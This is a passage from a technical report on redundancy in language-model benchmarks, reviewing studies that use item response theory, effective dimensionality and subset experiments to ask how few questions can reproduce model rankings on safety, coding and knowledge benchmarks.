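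Spagliardi and colleagues point out that the fitted abilities of these 67 models still range from 1.19 to 6.06, which they see as extra resolution at the top of the scale. The range is wide partly because the scale stretches small differences between scores close to 100%. A model that scores 0.999 has failed one question, only one fewer than a model that scores 0.998.

### Did a long tail make selection pay?

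If a few questions hold most of the information, choosing them should work better than drawing questions at random, and the advantage should be largest where discrimination varies most. To test this, Spagliardi and colleagues set aside ten models at random, fitted the item response model to the others, and used it to choose questions. They compared the ranking of the ten models on the chosen questions with their ranking on the full benchmark, and averaged the results over 70 to 100 random splits.

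One method was adaptive, choosing each model's next question based on its answers so far. Five others produced fixed lists of questions for all models. The table gives Spearman's rho at the number of questions where the adaptive method first reached 0.90. It never reached 0.90 on SafetyBench, where the researchers stopped at just over 3,000 questions. The last column shows the better of two random baselines.

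| Benchmark | Questions used | Adaptive choice | Fixed lists | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 78 | 0.90 | 0.81–0.87 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.81–0.92 | 0.97 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.83–0.89 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 51 | 0.91 | 0.68–0.91 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench | 17 | 0.90 | 0.83–0.94 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafety | 20 | 0.91 | 0.83–0.92 | 0.75 |

On AIR-Bench, six adaptively chosen questions out of 5,694 were enough to reach a correlation of 0.91. With ten models, this means that a model is typically about one place away from its position on the full benchmark, compared with about two places for six random questions. The adaptive method could choose a different six for each model, and no single list of six did quite as well.

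The advantage of adaptive choice on AIR-Bench also disappeared quickly. At 38 questions, random choice reached 0.93 and adaptive choice 0.94. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest that adaptive choice runs out of highly discriminating questions, while larger random samples start to include them by chance. The second part seems doubtful, because 38 random questions are 0.7% of the benchmark and would on average include only 0.7% of its highly discriminating questions. More likely, the models differ so much in safety that a few dozen ordinary questions are enough to rank them.

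This matters for the third reading of the 10% claim, which is about reproducing the ranking. A random 0.7% of AIR-Bench reproduces the ranking of ten models almost perfectly, so a tiny subset's success is not in itself evidence that information is concentrated in particular questions. The evidence for concentration is how much better a selected subset does than a random one of the same size.

The coefficient of variation did not predict that advantage. SimpleSafety has the most uniform questions of the six benchmarks, yet adaptive choice beat random choice there by 0.16, almost as much as on AIR-Bench. Some of that agreement is automatic, because the 20 chosen questions are a fifth of the benchmark. On WMDP-Bio, which has the highest coefficient, the advantage was only 0.04. The rank correlation between the coefficient and the advantage is about −0.3. Six benchmarks compared at different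 subset sizes can't establish a negative relationship, but they don't support a positive one. Spagliardi and colleagues still recommend the coefficient as a rule of thumb, but accept that it explains only part of the variation.

SafetyBench is the most instructive example of adaptive selection failing. With 19 questions, adaptive selection by Fisher information reached about 0.71, against 0.46 for random selection. The two were level by 68 questions. Random selection passed 0.90 at about 556 questions, while adaptive selection had reached only 0.82 after 3,000. Random questions scored with the same item response model reached 0.97, so the model wasn't the problem. The questions it rated as most informative must have ranked the language models differently from the rest of the benchmark.

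There are two plausible reasons for this. The fits used answers from only 19 of the 29 models, with the other ten set aside, so some of the highest estimates were probably due to luck. The chosen questions may also have covered too narrow a range. With 68 questions, a fixed list that drew equally from four levels of difficulty reached 0.84, compared with 0.70 for adaptive choice and 0.68 for a similar list without this rule. A question can be very informative about the single ability that a statistical model estimates and still be a poor sample of what the benchmark's total score measures.

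### Sharp questions that strong models have outgrown

*Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) collected answers from 12 models to 41,871 questions in 11 benchmarks. Eight of the models were strong for their time, including DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5. The researchers added four weak ones because strong models alone would have answered most of the questions correctly. Their statistical model extends the two-parameter model with a floor and a ceiling on the chance of a correct answer. The floor accounts for lucky guesses, and the ceiling accounts for questions that even very able models sometimes miss.

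The benchmarks rank very differently by average discrimination than by average Fisher information. MATH, a set of competition problems, had the highest discrimination of the eleven and the second-lowest information. GSM8K had the second-highest discrimination and the lowest information. GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, had the lowest discrimination and the highest information.

Questions with high discrimination give little information about models whose ability is far above the questions' difficulty. Zhou and colleagues found few questions with a difficulty above 1.0, while DeepSeek-V3 had an estimated ability well above 3.0. At that distance, a question with lower discrimination can give more information. In the simpler two-parameter model, a question of difficulty 1 gives 0.07 of information about a language model of ability 3 if its discrimination is 2, and 0.10 if its discrimination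 is 1.

To see whether this affects rankings, the researchers compared the model rankings from several sets of questions with a ranking from two public sites where people vote on models' answers. The table gives Kendall's tau, first for the full range of models and then without the weak ones.

| Questions used | With weak models | Strong models only |
|---|---|---|
| All 41,871 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 at random | 0.64 | 0.24 |
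| 1,000 with the highest discrimination | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 with the highest Fisher information | 0.69 | 0.90 |

Without the weak models, the variance of scores on the 1,000 most discriminating questions rounded to zero. These questions clearly separate weak models from strong ones but barely distinguish among the strong ones. Selecting questions by how well they discriminate across a mixed group of models risks producing such a set.

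The 0.90 for Fisher information deserves some caution. The published values fit a comparison of only seven strong models, which form 21 pairs. If so, 0.90 means one pair in the wrong order and 0.24 means eight. The researchers do not mention setting any models aside when they chose the questions. HellaSwag and MMLU supply 58% of the full collection, so the improvement may partly come from giving less weight to these two old, easy benchmarks.

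Using only twelve models also makes repetition unavoidable. Their right-or-wrong answers can form only 4,096 response patterns, so the 41,871 questions must average at least ten per pattern that occurs, however different the questions are. A larger group of models might reveal differences between questions that share a pattern.

### Saturation with more models and newer ones

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined two larger groups of models in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, previously titled *Position*. In the first group, 66 models from before November 2023 answered 567 MMLU questions. In the second, 72 models from after June 2024 answered 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions. Each correlation in the table is between success on one question and the score on all the others.

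| Share of models that passed | MMLU questions | Average correlation | MMLU-Pro questions | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 144 | −0.02 | 86 | 0.06 |
| 20% to 40% | 172 | 0.14 | 86 | 0.29 |
| 40% to 60% | 175 | 0.42 | 152 | 0.47 |
| 60% to 80% | 74 | 0.46 | 281 | 0.59 |
| 80% or more, but not all | 2 | 0.38 | 373 | 0.50 |

All 72 models got the same result on only 22 (2.2%) of the 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, which are not in the table. On IndiaFinBench, all 12 models got the same result on 36.5% of questions. This gap doesn't show that MMLU-Pro has far fewer uninformative questions, because a single differing result breaks unanimity, making it much rarer among 72 models than among 12.

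Jiang and colleagues see rapid saturation in the 373 questions that at least 80% of the models passed. These questions still have an average correlation of 0.50 with the rest of the test, so they separate weaker models from stronger ones, but they separate fewer pairs of models. If we place each question at the midpoint of its pass-rate band, the 519 questions that between 20% and 80% of the models passed account for about three quarters of all separations. This is another mild concentration, found with six times as many models as Pall used.

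The hardest questions show almost no relation to overall performance. On 144 of the 567 MMLU questions, fewer than 20% of the models answered correctly, although random guessing among the four options would give a pass rate of 25%. A designer who kept only this hardest quarter of the set would keep its least useful part. Tempting wrong options or wrong answer keys could explain the low pass rates, and some of the early models may have failed to answer in the required format.

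A question can separate models well for an irrelevant reason. Jiang and colleagues also analysed a set of basic deduction puzzles from the bAbI benchmark. A typical puzzle states which animals fear which others, adds that Emily is a wolf, and asks what Emily is afraid of. The researchers grouped the questions by how models performed on them and found three clusters that matched the correct answers almost exactly. One contained all the puzzles with the answer "sheep", another nearly all those with "wolf", and the third nearly all those with "mouse" or "cat". The models seem to differ partly in which animal they tend to name, but in a response matrix this looks like a difference in deduction.

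*EduArt* (Spinaci, Klic and Colavizza, 2026) tested twelve models from 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 871 art history questions from Italian school exercises and American examinations. All twelve models answered the same 40 questions correctly, and 37 of those were multiple-choice questions with a single right answer. A wider group of 195 questions had an average score of at least 90%. Because some formats give partial credit, these counts aren't directly comparable with Pall's.

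Spinaci and colleagues class 684 of the 831 non-unanimous questions (82.3%) as good discriminators, meaning that their correlation with the total score was at least 0.30. This threshold is low with only twelve models, because a question unrelated to ability would reach it by chance about one time in six.

A single weak model can also produce a high correlation. On the single-answer multiple-choice questions, Pixtral Large scored 28.6%, the next weakest model 62.7%, and the other ten between 82.7% and 96.5%. A question that only Pixtral Large failed would correlate at 0.88 with those scores, even though it would not distinguish among the other eleven models. Spinaci and colleagues recognise that although this format had the highest average discrimination of the seven they used, 0.61, its questions mostly separate weak models from capable ones, and the confidence intervals of the top five models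 overlap.

A different format separated the leaders much better. When models had to find the wrong words in a text, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 6.2%, compared with a gap of 1.4 points on multiple choice, although the average discrimination was lower, at 0.45. There were only 49 error-finding questions, and such a low score for a strong model could partly reflect trouble with the instructions. Still, the result suggests that new formats may reveal differences that more questions in a saturated format would not.

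### What questions without separations are still good for

Removing the unanimous questions from a benchmark makes the differences between models look larger without making them more certain. On IndiaFinBench, the top model under strict matching answered 364 of the 406 questions correctly and the bottom model 305. Without the 148 unanimous questions, their scores would fall from 89.7% and 75.1% to 85.7% and 62.8%. The gap would grow from 14.5 to 22.9 points, but the lead would still be 59 questions, and the two models would still differ on the same questions. The ranking of all twelve models would not change.

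The shorter test would be cheaper to run, but its scores would no longer measure performance on Indian financial regulation as a whole. A bank that wants to know how often a model will make mistakes in this area needs a test with the right proportion of easy questions. Pall chose the questions to cover the subject, and concludes that covering a subject and telling models apart are different goals, and that expert effort on one does little for the other.

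The unanimous questions may also separate models outside Pall's twelve, such as one that lost accuracy when its developer compressed it.

Leaving out unanimous questions could do more harm in safety testing. Before building their fixed lists, Spagliardi and colleagues discarded questions whose results barely varied between models. With the numbers of models they had, this removed the questions on which every calibration model gave the same result, including any that all of them handled safely. This does not affect how those models rank. But if a new model gave a dangerous answer to one of the discarded questions, a test using only the fixed list would miss it.

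## Correlation studies: how many different signals a benchmark contains

Counting separated pairs or adding up Fisher information gives full credit even to a question that repeats another. To detect repetition, researchers compare the response patterns of all the questions at once and estimate how many underlying patterns would explain them.

### Effective dimensionality

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, measure how many different signals a benchmark contains using *effective dimensionality*. They first centre each question by subtracting the share of models that passed it from each model's score, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If half the models pass, each pass becomes 0.5 and each fail −0.5. A question that every model passes becomes a column of zeros and has no further effect. Centring removes differences in difficulty between questions, leaving only differences between models.

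They then split the centred matrix into components with a standard technique, singular value decomposition. Each component is a simple pattern with one score per model and one weight per question. The strongest component usually gives capable models high scores and most questions positive weights, so it represents overall ability. A component's *singular value*, σ, measures its strength, and σ² is proportional to the variation that it accounts for. The last step turns these strengths into one number:

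ED = (Σσ²)² / Σσ⁴

Take a benchmark with four components whose σ² add up to 100:

| σ² of the four components | Calculation | Effective dimensionality |
|---|---|---|
| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 10,000 / 9,412 | 1.06 |
| 70, 10, 10, 10 | 10,000 / 5,200 | 1.92 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 10,000 / 2,500 | 4.00 |

Effective dimensionality is close to 1 when one component dominates, and it equals the number of components when they are all equal. The toy matrix of four models and five questions has an effective dimensionality of 1.99. Without question 5, which models A and C passed, it would be 1.36. The formula gives 1.99 whether question 5 reflects a second skill or a lucky guess.

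If T questions all have the same variance, their effective dimensionality equals T / (1 + (T − 1)q), where q is the average squared correlation between two questions. The formula for the effective number of questions is similar, but it uses ρ, the correlation left over after accounting for ability. Correlation due to a shared ability also lowers the effective dimensionality, so a thousand questions about one skill can have an effective dimensionality near 1 and still measure that skill very precisely.

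The second formula also gives a baseline for random answers. With N models, the squared correlations between unrelated questions average about 1/N by chance. Substituting 1/N for q gives an effective dimensionality of roughly TN / (T + N), the value Sha and Zhao derive from random matrix theory for a table of random answers. This is very high, limited mainly by the number of questions or models, whichever is smaller.

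### Four benchmarks compared

Sha and Zhao calculated the measure for 22 benchmarks, four of which appear below. Two of the four have not been mentioned earlier in this report. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests whether models call software functions correctly. BigCodeBench consists of practical programming tasks, and a model passes a task if its code passes a set of tests.

| Benchmark | Questions | Models | Effective dimensionality | Value for random answers | Share of variation in the first component |
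|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 1,000 | 109 | 1.5 | 98 | 81.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,257 | 47 | 6.8 | 47 | 36.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 134 | 7.9 | 106 | 34.4% |
| BigCodeBench | 1,140 | 153 | 28.9 | 135 | 16.5% |

All four fall far below the value for random answers, so their questions overlap a great deal. But most of the difference between the benchmarks comes from the first component. If that component accounts for a share s of the variation, effective dimensionality can't exceed 1/s², which is 1.5 for BFCL, 7.5 for MMLU-Pro and 8.5 for SWE-bench Verified. The measured values are close to these limits, so for these three benchmarks effective dimensionality mostly reflects how strongly overall ability affects the results and is a poor guide to how many other skills there are.

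The values also depend on which models were tested. MMLU-Pro's effective dimensionality is 20.8 with 118 models from another source instead of 47, and BigCodeBench's drops from 29 to 7 with only 10 of its 153 models. The small difference in the table between MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench Verified is therefore not meaningful, but the large differences are more reliable. When Sha and Zhao cut six benchmarks down to 300 questions and 50 models each, BigCodeBench still had an effective dimensionality of 19.7, compared with 7.5 for SWE-bench Verified and 1.5 for BFCL.

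A group of similarly capable models can give a different result from a mixed group. Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, applied the same formula to the six benchmark totals on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and found 1.88 for 458 models but 2.86 for the stronger half. Narrowing the range of ability weakens the first component, which explains part of the difference. It can't explain all of it, because Sha and Zhao found only 1.40 among 500 models of upper-middle ability on the same leaderboard, compared with 2.52 among the strongest. They suggest that the top models come from developers with more varied approaches to training.

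### Which of the components hold up

Effective dimensionality overstates the number of separate abilities, partly because two questions correlate less when they differ in difficulty, even if they rank the models consistently. Questions 2 and 3 of the toy matrix are an example. If 95% of models pass one question and 5% pass another, the correlation can't exceed about 0.05.

The *tetrachoric correlation* corrects for this. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* explains that it assumes each result comes from an unseen continuous quantity, and that a model passes when this quantity exceeds the question's threshold. The estimate is the correlation between the two questions' unseen quantities that best fits how many models passed both questions, only one, or neither. For questions 2 and 3 of the toy matrix, it would be 1 instead of 0.58, because no model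 passes question 3 and fails question 2. With this correction, effective dimensionality falls to about 16 for BigCodeBench, 4 for SWE-bench Verified and MMLU-Pro, and 1 for BFCL.

Even the corrected figures are probably too high. When Sha and Zhao simulated benchmarks with a known number of abilities, the uncorrected measure was 1.5 to 8 times too large, with the greatest excess when there were few abilities. The correction removes only about half of the measured value. The measure did put the simulated benchmarks in nearly the right order, which supports using it to compare benchmarks but not to count the abilities in them.

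Comparing the real components with those in shuffled data gives a better count. Sha and Zhao shuffled the BigCodeBench results 100 times to break up real patterns, and kept a component only if it was stronger than 95% of its counterparts in the shuffled versions. Eight components passed. The first was 12 times as strong as its shuffled counterpart, but the eighth was only 3% stronger. The difference between benchmarks is also smaller with this kind of count. BigCodeBench has 19 times the effective dimensionality of BFCL, but a similar test in an appendix found nine components in BigCodeBench and three in BFCL. Elsewhere the paper reports only one for BFCL.

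Such counts can also vary with the statistical criterion. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed the results of eight safety benchmarks. Two of its criteria indicated three factors, another indicated two, and no number of factors met a fourth. The paper concludes only that there are at least two factors.

A component that beats shuffled data may still depend on the particular models tested. To check this, Sha and Zhao split the BigCodeBench models into two random halves 50 times and compared the components from each half. The first component correlated at 0.86 between halves, the second at 0.69, and the rest below 0.5. With only about 76 models in each half, a weak but real component could easily fail to reappear. The third to eighth components may therefore still be real, but 153 models are too few to establish what they are.

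A component can have a plausible interpretation without being stable. The second component separates models specialised for code from general-purpose ones, and it recurs fairly well. The ninth separates web-scraping tasks from data-analysis tasks just as clearly, but it fails both the shuffling test and the split-half test.

Three components reproduced the ranking of the models on all of BigCodeBench almost perfectly, with a Kendall's tau of 0.997. This close match is not very surprising, because the ranking uses total scores and the first component already represents overall ability. The three components also draw on the results of all 1,140 tasks, so this doesn't mean a few tasks would be enough to rank the models. To reach a tau of 0.95 with a subset of the tasks, Sha and Zhao needed 56% of BigCodeBench, compared with 8% of BFCL.

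### Topic labels and response patterns

BigCodeBench has the most varied response patterns of the 22 benchmarks, although it covers only practical programming. Sha and Zhao tested whether the variety came from the software libraries that the tasks use. The effective dimensionality was about 18 for 100 tasks that all used pandas, a library for working with tables of data, and about 19 for 100 tasks from seven libraries. It was about 10 for the 100 tasks with the most similar response patterns.

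Sha and Zhao also tried to predict the correlation between two tasks from visible features, but shared libraries, differences in difficulty and the length of the solutions together explained only 10.6% of the variance. They attribute the rest to the logic of each task, such as its algorithm and how its specification has to be understood, but they didn't measure this. Some of the rest must be chance, because with 153 models, chance alone gives the correlation between two unrelated tasks a standard deviation of about 0.08, and the average size of the correlations on BigCodeBench is only 0.13.

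SWE-bench Verified has more uniform patterns, with an average correlation of 0.27. Its tasks share a routine of reading a bug report, finding the relevant code, editing it and running tests. Sha and Zhao think this is why the same systems tend to pass them.

Other benchmarks have categories whose scores largely overlap. BFCL's 20 categories form seven groups based on how models score on them. Simple function calls in Python, Java and JavaScript have separate categories, but their scores correlate at up to 0.84. Scores on MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects correlate even more strongly, at 0.95 on average and 0.99 for mathematics and physics. The benchmark's effective dimensionality is 1.1 when calculated from subject scores, compared with 6.8 when calculated from individual questions. This gap follows from the Spearman–Brown formula, because each subject score averages hundreds of questions.

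Sha and Zhao report a correlation of −0.04 between the number of categories and effective dimensionality across 12 benchmarks, but +0.96 when they leave out BigCodeBench. Because the result depends so heavily on one benchmark, it doesn't establish whether the two are related. The figures are also hard to reconcile as rank correlations, because adding one benchmark to eleven that correlate at 0.96 can't lower the correlation much below 0.5.

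Benchmark labels do carry some information, though. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used single-question results from more than 4,000 language models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. A statistical model with one general ability predicted whether withheld answers were right with an *AUC* of 0.90. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Adding a separate ability for each of the six benchmarks raised the AUC to 0.95. But flexible statistical models of this type could still fit the correlations well when the researchers assigned questions to benchmarks at random, so some of the similarity between questions extends across benchmarks.

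The way a benchmark scores answers can create this kind of similarity. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analyzed the 48 benchmarks that gave reliable rankings. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. Benchmarks in which a language model judges free-form answers were especially alike. Likewise, scores for gender bias and racial bias on the same benchmark agreed more closely than scores for gender bias on two different benchmarks.

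### An apparent decline on SWE-bench

The effective dimensionality of SWE-bench Verified fell by 28% as the average share of tasks that systems solved rose from 25% to 66%. This decline could mean that newer systems increasingly pass and fail the same tasks. It could also result from saturation, because a task that nearly every system solves has little variance and so contributes little to the calculation.

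To separate the two explanations, Sha and Zhao repeated the analysis on the 70 tasks whose variance had changed by less than 20% between early and late systems. On these tasks, effective dimensionality moved between 13.6 and 18.2 with no trend, which suggests that saturation caused at least part of the original decline.

But the 70 tasks are unrepresentative. Variance is the same at a pass rate of 30% as at 70%, so the set can include both tasks that became much easier and tasks on which systems barely improved. The set's effective dimensionality is also about twice the whole benchmark's 7.9. The systems could have become more alike on the other 430 tasks without this check detecting it.

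A similar check on the Open LLM Leaderboard gave the opposite result. Effective dimensionality fell from the weakest models to the upper-middle ones, and it fell more steadily when Sha and Zhao gave every benchmark the same variance within each group. Saturation doesn't explain this decline, but the check compares models of different strength rather than tracking a trend over time.

### IFEval and the value of weak correlations

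The Open LLM Leaderboard averages six benchmarks. Two of them, BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) and MMLU-Pro, rank its 4,576 models almost identically, with a Spearman's rho of 0.96. IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check, correlates least with the others.

Sha and Zhao removed the benchmarks from the leaderboard one at a time. Removing MMLU-Pro changed the effective dimensionality, originally 1.66, by less than 0.02. Removing IFEval, which agreed least with the other benchmarks, changed it by 0.30, the largest change for any benchmark. The ranking also changed more without IFEval, with a Kendall's tau of 0.83 against the original ranking, compared with 0.95 without MMLU-Pro.

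Weak correlations alone would not show that IFEval measures anything. A column of random numbers on the same scale would correlate with nothing, and adding it to the six scores would raise effective dimensionality by about 0.5. Hardy and colleagues provide better evidence. They separated what is specific to IFEval from general ability and related it to how developers had built each model. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions, had a large positive effect that was very stable across their analyses (a reliability of 0.99 out of 1). Model size had no clear effect. IFEval therefore detects a repeatable difference that one would expect a test of instruction-following to find, though some of it may reflect whether the leaderboard formatted its prompts as a chat.

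Replacing a benchmark is also a different problem from reproducing the overall ranking. Sha and Zhao chose three benchmarks for their independence, IFEval, MATH and MuSR (a test of multi-step reasoning), but these reproduced the full ranking with a tau of only 0.84. The best set of four reached 0.94 and contained both BBH and MMLU-Pro. The leaderboard's average counts their shared signal twice, so a subset that also counts it twice comes closer to that average.

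Even a nearly redundant benchmark can affect the top of a leaderboard. When Sha and Zhao left out MMLU-Pro, the leading model fell to fourth place, and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places.

### Redundancy inside the model

Measuring redundancy from response patterns requires running many models. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the developers of the Qwen models, tests an approach that needs less computation because it uses the internal activity of a single model. It uses *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that represent a model's activity on a piece of text as a short list of active features, selected from tens of thousands. Some features correspond to recognisable properties, such as the text being in Chinese.

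Redundant questions should activate the same features. For example, one GSM8K problem is to find the percentage of a woman's spools of thread that are blue, and one MATH problem is to find the percentage of another woman's socks that are red. Both require the same calculation, despite their different wording.

For each benchmark, the researchers drew random subsets of questions of every size and recorded what share of the benchmark's features each subset activated. A benchmark counts as redundant if small subsets activate most of its features and each question adds few new ones. They compared this with a performance-based measure, the average Kendall's tau between the ranking of 26 partly trained models on random subsets and their ranking on the full benchmark. Across 17 benchmarks, the two measures had a Spearman's rho of about 0.85.

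Both measures tend to rise with the number of questions, which may explain some of the agreement. Question count can't explain all of it, because GSM8K has fewer than half as many questions as MMLU-Redux but scores as more redundant, and SuperGPQA has fairly low redundancy even with 26,529 questions.

This result seems to conflict with the 10.6% from BigCodeBench, where visible features barely predicted which tasks would have similar response patterns. Internal features may capture a problem's structure better than a list of software libraries does. But even if the two kinds of features were equally good, both findings could hold, because the BigCodeBench result concerns pairs of tasks and this one concerns averages over whole benchmarks.

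Suppose features explain a tenth of the variance in similarity between pairs of questions, a correlation of about 0.32. The unexplained variance is then nine times the explained variance. Averaging 100 independent pairs from each benchmark reduces the unexplained variance to 0.09 times the explained variance, provided that the features differ as much between benchmarks as between pairs. The correlation between the averages would then be 0.96. Features that are nearly useless for choosing between two particular questions can therefore be very good at identifying which benchmarks contain a lot of repetition.

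A developer could reasonably use the Qwen-Scope measure to decide which benchmark to shorten. The measure provides much less support for deleting a particular question because its features or wording resemble another question's.

*Qwen-Scope* also compares 28 pairs of benchmarks and finds that the overlap in features had a correlation of 0.68 with the similarity of the models' scores, or 0.76 after controlling for general ability as measured by MMLU. MATH activates 63% of the features that GSM8K does, while GSM8K activates only 10% of those that MATH does. *Qwen-Scope* concludes that a test suite with MATH can drop GSM8K with little loss. That may be true for ranking models, but MATH doesn't activate over a third of GSM8K's features.

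### When totals and single questions disagree

Two benchmarks' total scores can correlate even when results on their individual questions suggest that they measure different things. Desai and colleagues checked for this on the 37 benchmarks with suitable right-or-wrong results. For each pair of benchmarks, they withheld a fifth of the results and predicted them once by giving each language model a single ability and once by giving it a separate ability for each benchmark. A larger gain in AUC from using separate abilities indicates a greater difference between the two benchmarks.

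Among benchmarks of capabilities such as knowledge and reasoning, the average gain was only 0.012, so one ability predicted the answers almost as well as two. This agrees with the benchmark totals, which correlated about as strongly between knowledge and reasoning as within either. For most other pairs the two methods also agreed, but Desai and colleagues highlight three exceptions:

| Pair of benchmarks | Correlation of rankings | Gain from separate abilities |
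|---|---|---|
| CALM (social bias) and EntityMatching (matching database records) | 0.57 | 0.063 |
| SGBench multiple choice (refusal) and Synthetic Reasoning | 0.51 | 0.035 |
| SGBench multiple choice (refusal) and LSAT (law school admission) | 0.50 | 0.030 |

The question-level result is a reason not to drop CALM from a suite that already has a reasoning test, even though the rankings alone might suggest that CALM largely tests reasoning too. The two results seem to disagree partly because it is easy to expect too much of the correlation between rankings. Even a correlation of 0.57 leaves about two thirds of the variance in one ranking unexplained by the other. It is enough to show that strong models tend to do well on both benchmarks, but models of similar strength can still differ considerably.

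The question-level method has a weakness too, because it can miss strong negative relationships between benchmarks. It found one of the largest average gains, 0.062, between benchmarks of refusal, which reward models for declining harmful requests, and of over-refusal, which penalise them for declining harmless ones. These two kinds of benchmark are strongly but negatively related, because a cautious model does well on the first and badly on the second. A statistical model in which more ability always means more right answers can't represent a negative relationship with a single ability. Reversing the scores of one benchmark can reveal the relationship. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a group of refusal benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.78 after the researchers reversed the scores of one of them.

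Desai and colleagues' statistical model also assumes that every question discriminates equally well, which the response records in the previous section contradict. They treat neither method as decisive, and when the two disagree, they examine the questions themselves.

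## Subset experiments: how few questions reproduce a ranking

If many of a benchmark's questions repeat one another, a well-chosen subset should give nearly the same result as the whole benchmark. Most experiments that test this follow the same steps. Researchers set aside some of the models in a response matrix and use the rest, the calibration models, to choose a subset of questions. They then score the models they set aside on that subset alone and compare the results with those models' full scores. The AIR-Bench experiment, which used six questions to rank ten models, worked this way.

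Some agreement between subset and full-benchmark scores is automatic, because the full benchmark includes the subset. Even if scores on different questions were uncorrelated, scores on a random fraction f of the questions would correlate at √f with the total, which is 0.32 for a tenth of the questions and 0.71 for half.

### Order and scores

A subset can reproduce the order of the models without reproducing their scores, or the reverse. Take four models and two possible subsets:

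| Model | Full benchmark | Subset X | Subset Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 70% | 51% |
| B | 60% | 78% | 60% |
| C | 70% | 85% | 71.5% |
| D | 71% | 86% | 70% |

Subset X ranks the models perfectly (Spearman's rho is 1), but its questions are too easy, so its scores are 17 points too high on average. Subset Y's scores are off by less than a point on average, but it wrongly ranks C above D, which lowers its rho to 0.8.

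Subset X's scores are easy to correct. An evaluator can use the calibration models' results to fit a curve that converts subset scores into full scores, and most of the methods below include such a step. This can't correct subset Y's ranking, because a rising curve preserves the order of scores and leaves C above D.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks*, tested how many questions are needed to reproduce model rankings and scores on 18 benchmarks for multimodal models, which take images as well as text. They drew 100 random subsets of each size and averaged their agreement with the full benchmark, separately for the 50 strongest and the 50 weakest models. Half of the questions were typically enough to reproduce the ranking with a Spearman's rho of 0.95. Reproducing the scores with an R² of 0.95, which means that the subset scores predict 95% of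 the variation in the full scores, took more than 90% of the questions.

Part of this gap comes from the thresholds, because an R² of 0.95 is stricter than a correlation of 0.95. If half of the questions are just enough to reach the correlation, sampling theory suggests that about two thirds would be needed to reach the R², provided that all subsets were equally hard. The rest probably comes from subsets that happen to be easier or harder than the whole. As with subset X, this shifts every model's score in the same direction, which lowers R² without changing the models' order. A conversion curve might therefore have lowered the 90% considerably.

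Ranking the 50 strongest models took more questions than ranking the 50 weakest. On RealWorldQA, a test of everyday visual understanding, the strong group required nearly 80% of the questions. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that weak models tend to improve at everything together, while strong ones differ in what they are good at. The strong models' scores may also be closer together, which would make them harder to rank.

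The same study gives a reason not to treat low overlap as a virtue. Among four visual mathematics benchmarks, MathVista agreed least with the others in its ranking of 37 models. But 30% to 40% of its questions test skills outside traditional mathematics, such as reading charts or answering general questions about pictures. Removing the general questions raised MathVista's agreement with the other three.

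### Representative questions and informative questions

*tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) looked for questions that could stand in for others. It grouped questions with similar patterns of model responses into clusters, kept the question nearest the centre of each cluster, and weighted it by the cluster's size. For example, if three clusters contain 50%, 30% and 20% of a benchmark's questions, a new model that passes only the first and third representatives gets an estimated score of 70%.

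With 100 such clusters per benchmark, the estimates were within about 2 points of the full score on average. On MMLU, which has 14,000 questions, the error for a batch of newly released models was 1.9 points. An estimate from 100 random questions with no correction would miss the full score by about 3 points on average for a model that scores 80%.

The method relies on response patterns that can be coincidental, and a model specialised for one field may not follow them. Maia Polo and colleagues therefore also clustered questions by their fitted difficulty and the abilities they require. They then combined a language model's actual answers with an item response model's predictions of how it would answer the remaining questions.

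Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024), in *metabench*, chose informative questions instead of representative ones. They used results from more than 5,000 language models on six benchmarks with 28,632 questions in total. After discarding very easy questions and those that barely correlated with the total score, they cut each benchmark to 350 questions by trying 10,000 random subsets and keeping the best. They then fitted an item response model, divided the ability scale into bands, and picked the question with the highest Fisher information in each band, so that the chosen questions would not all measure the same narrow range of ability.

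The final set has 858 questions, about 3% of the original. On models the researchers had set aside, it predicted the average of the six benchmark scores with a *root mean square error* of 0.58 points and a Spearman's rho of 0.998. Root mean square error is the square root of the average squared error, so large errors count more.

The advantage over random selection was smaller than these figures suggest. Predicting each benchmark's score from only its own chosen questions gave an average error of 1.60 points across the six benchmarks. The best of 10,000 random subsets of the same size averaged 1.74, and on GSM8K it had a lower error than the chosen questions (1.68 against 1.78). The comparison favors the random subsets, because Kipnis and colleagues picked the best one by its error on the test models.

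The researchers acknowledge that many of the 5,000 models are fine-tuned versions of one another. A model in the test set may therefore be closely related to some of the calibration models, which makes the test easier than one on a new generation of stronger models.

Small subsets are also easier to memorise. Kipnis and colleagues trained three small Llama models on the answers to one version of metabench, which raised the models' scores on that version by 5.8 to 8.1 points. The same models gained only 0.4 to 3.3 points on a second version with different questions. A developer who trains on a published subset can therefore raise a model's rank on that subset with little effect on the model's ability.

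### EssenceBench: filtering, then searching

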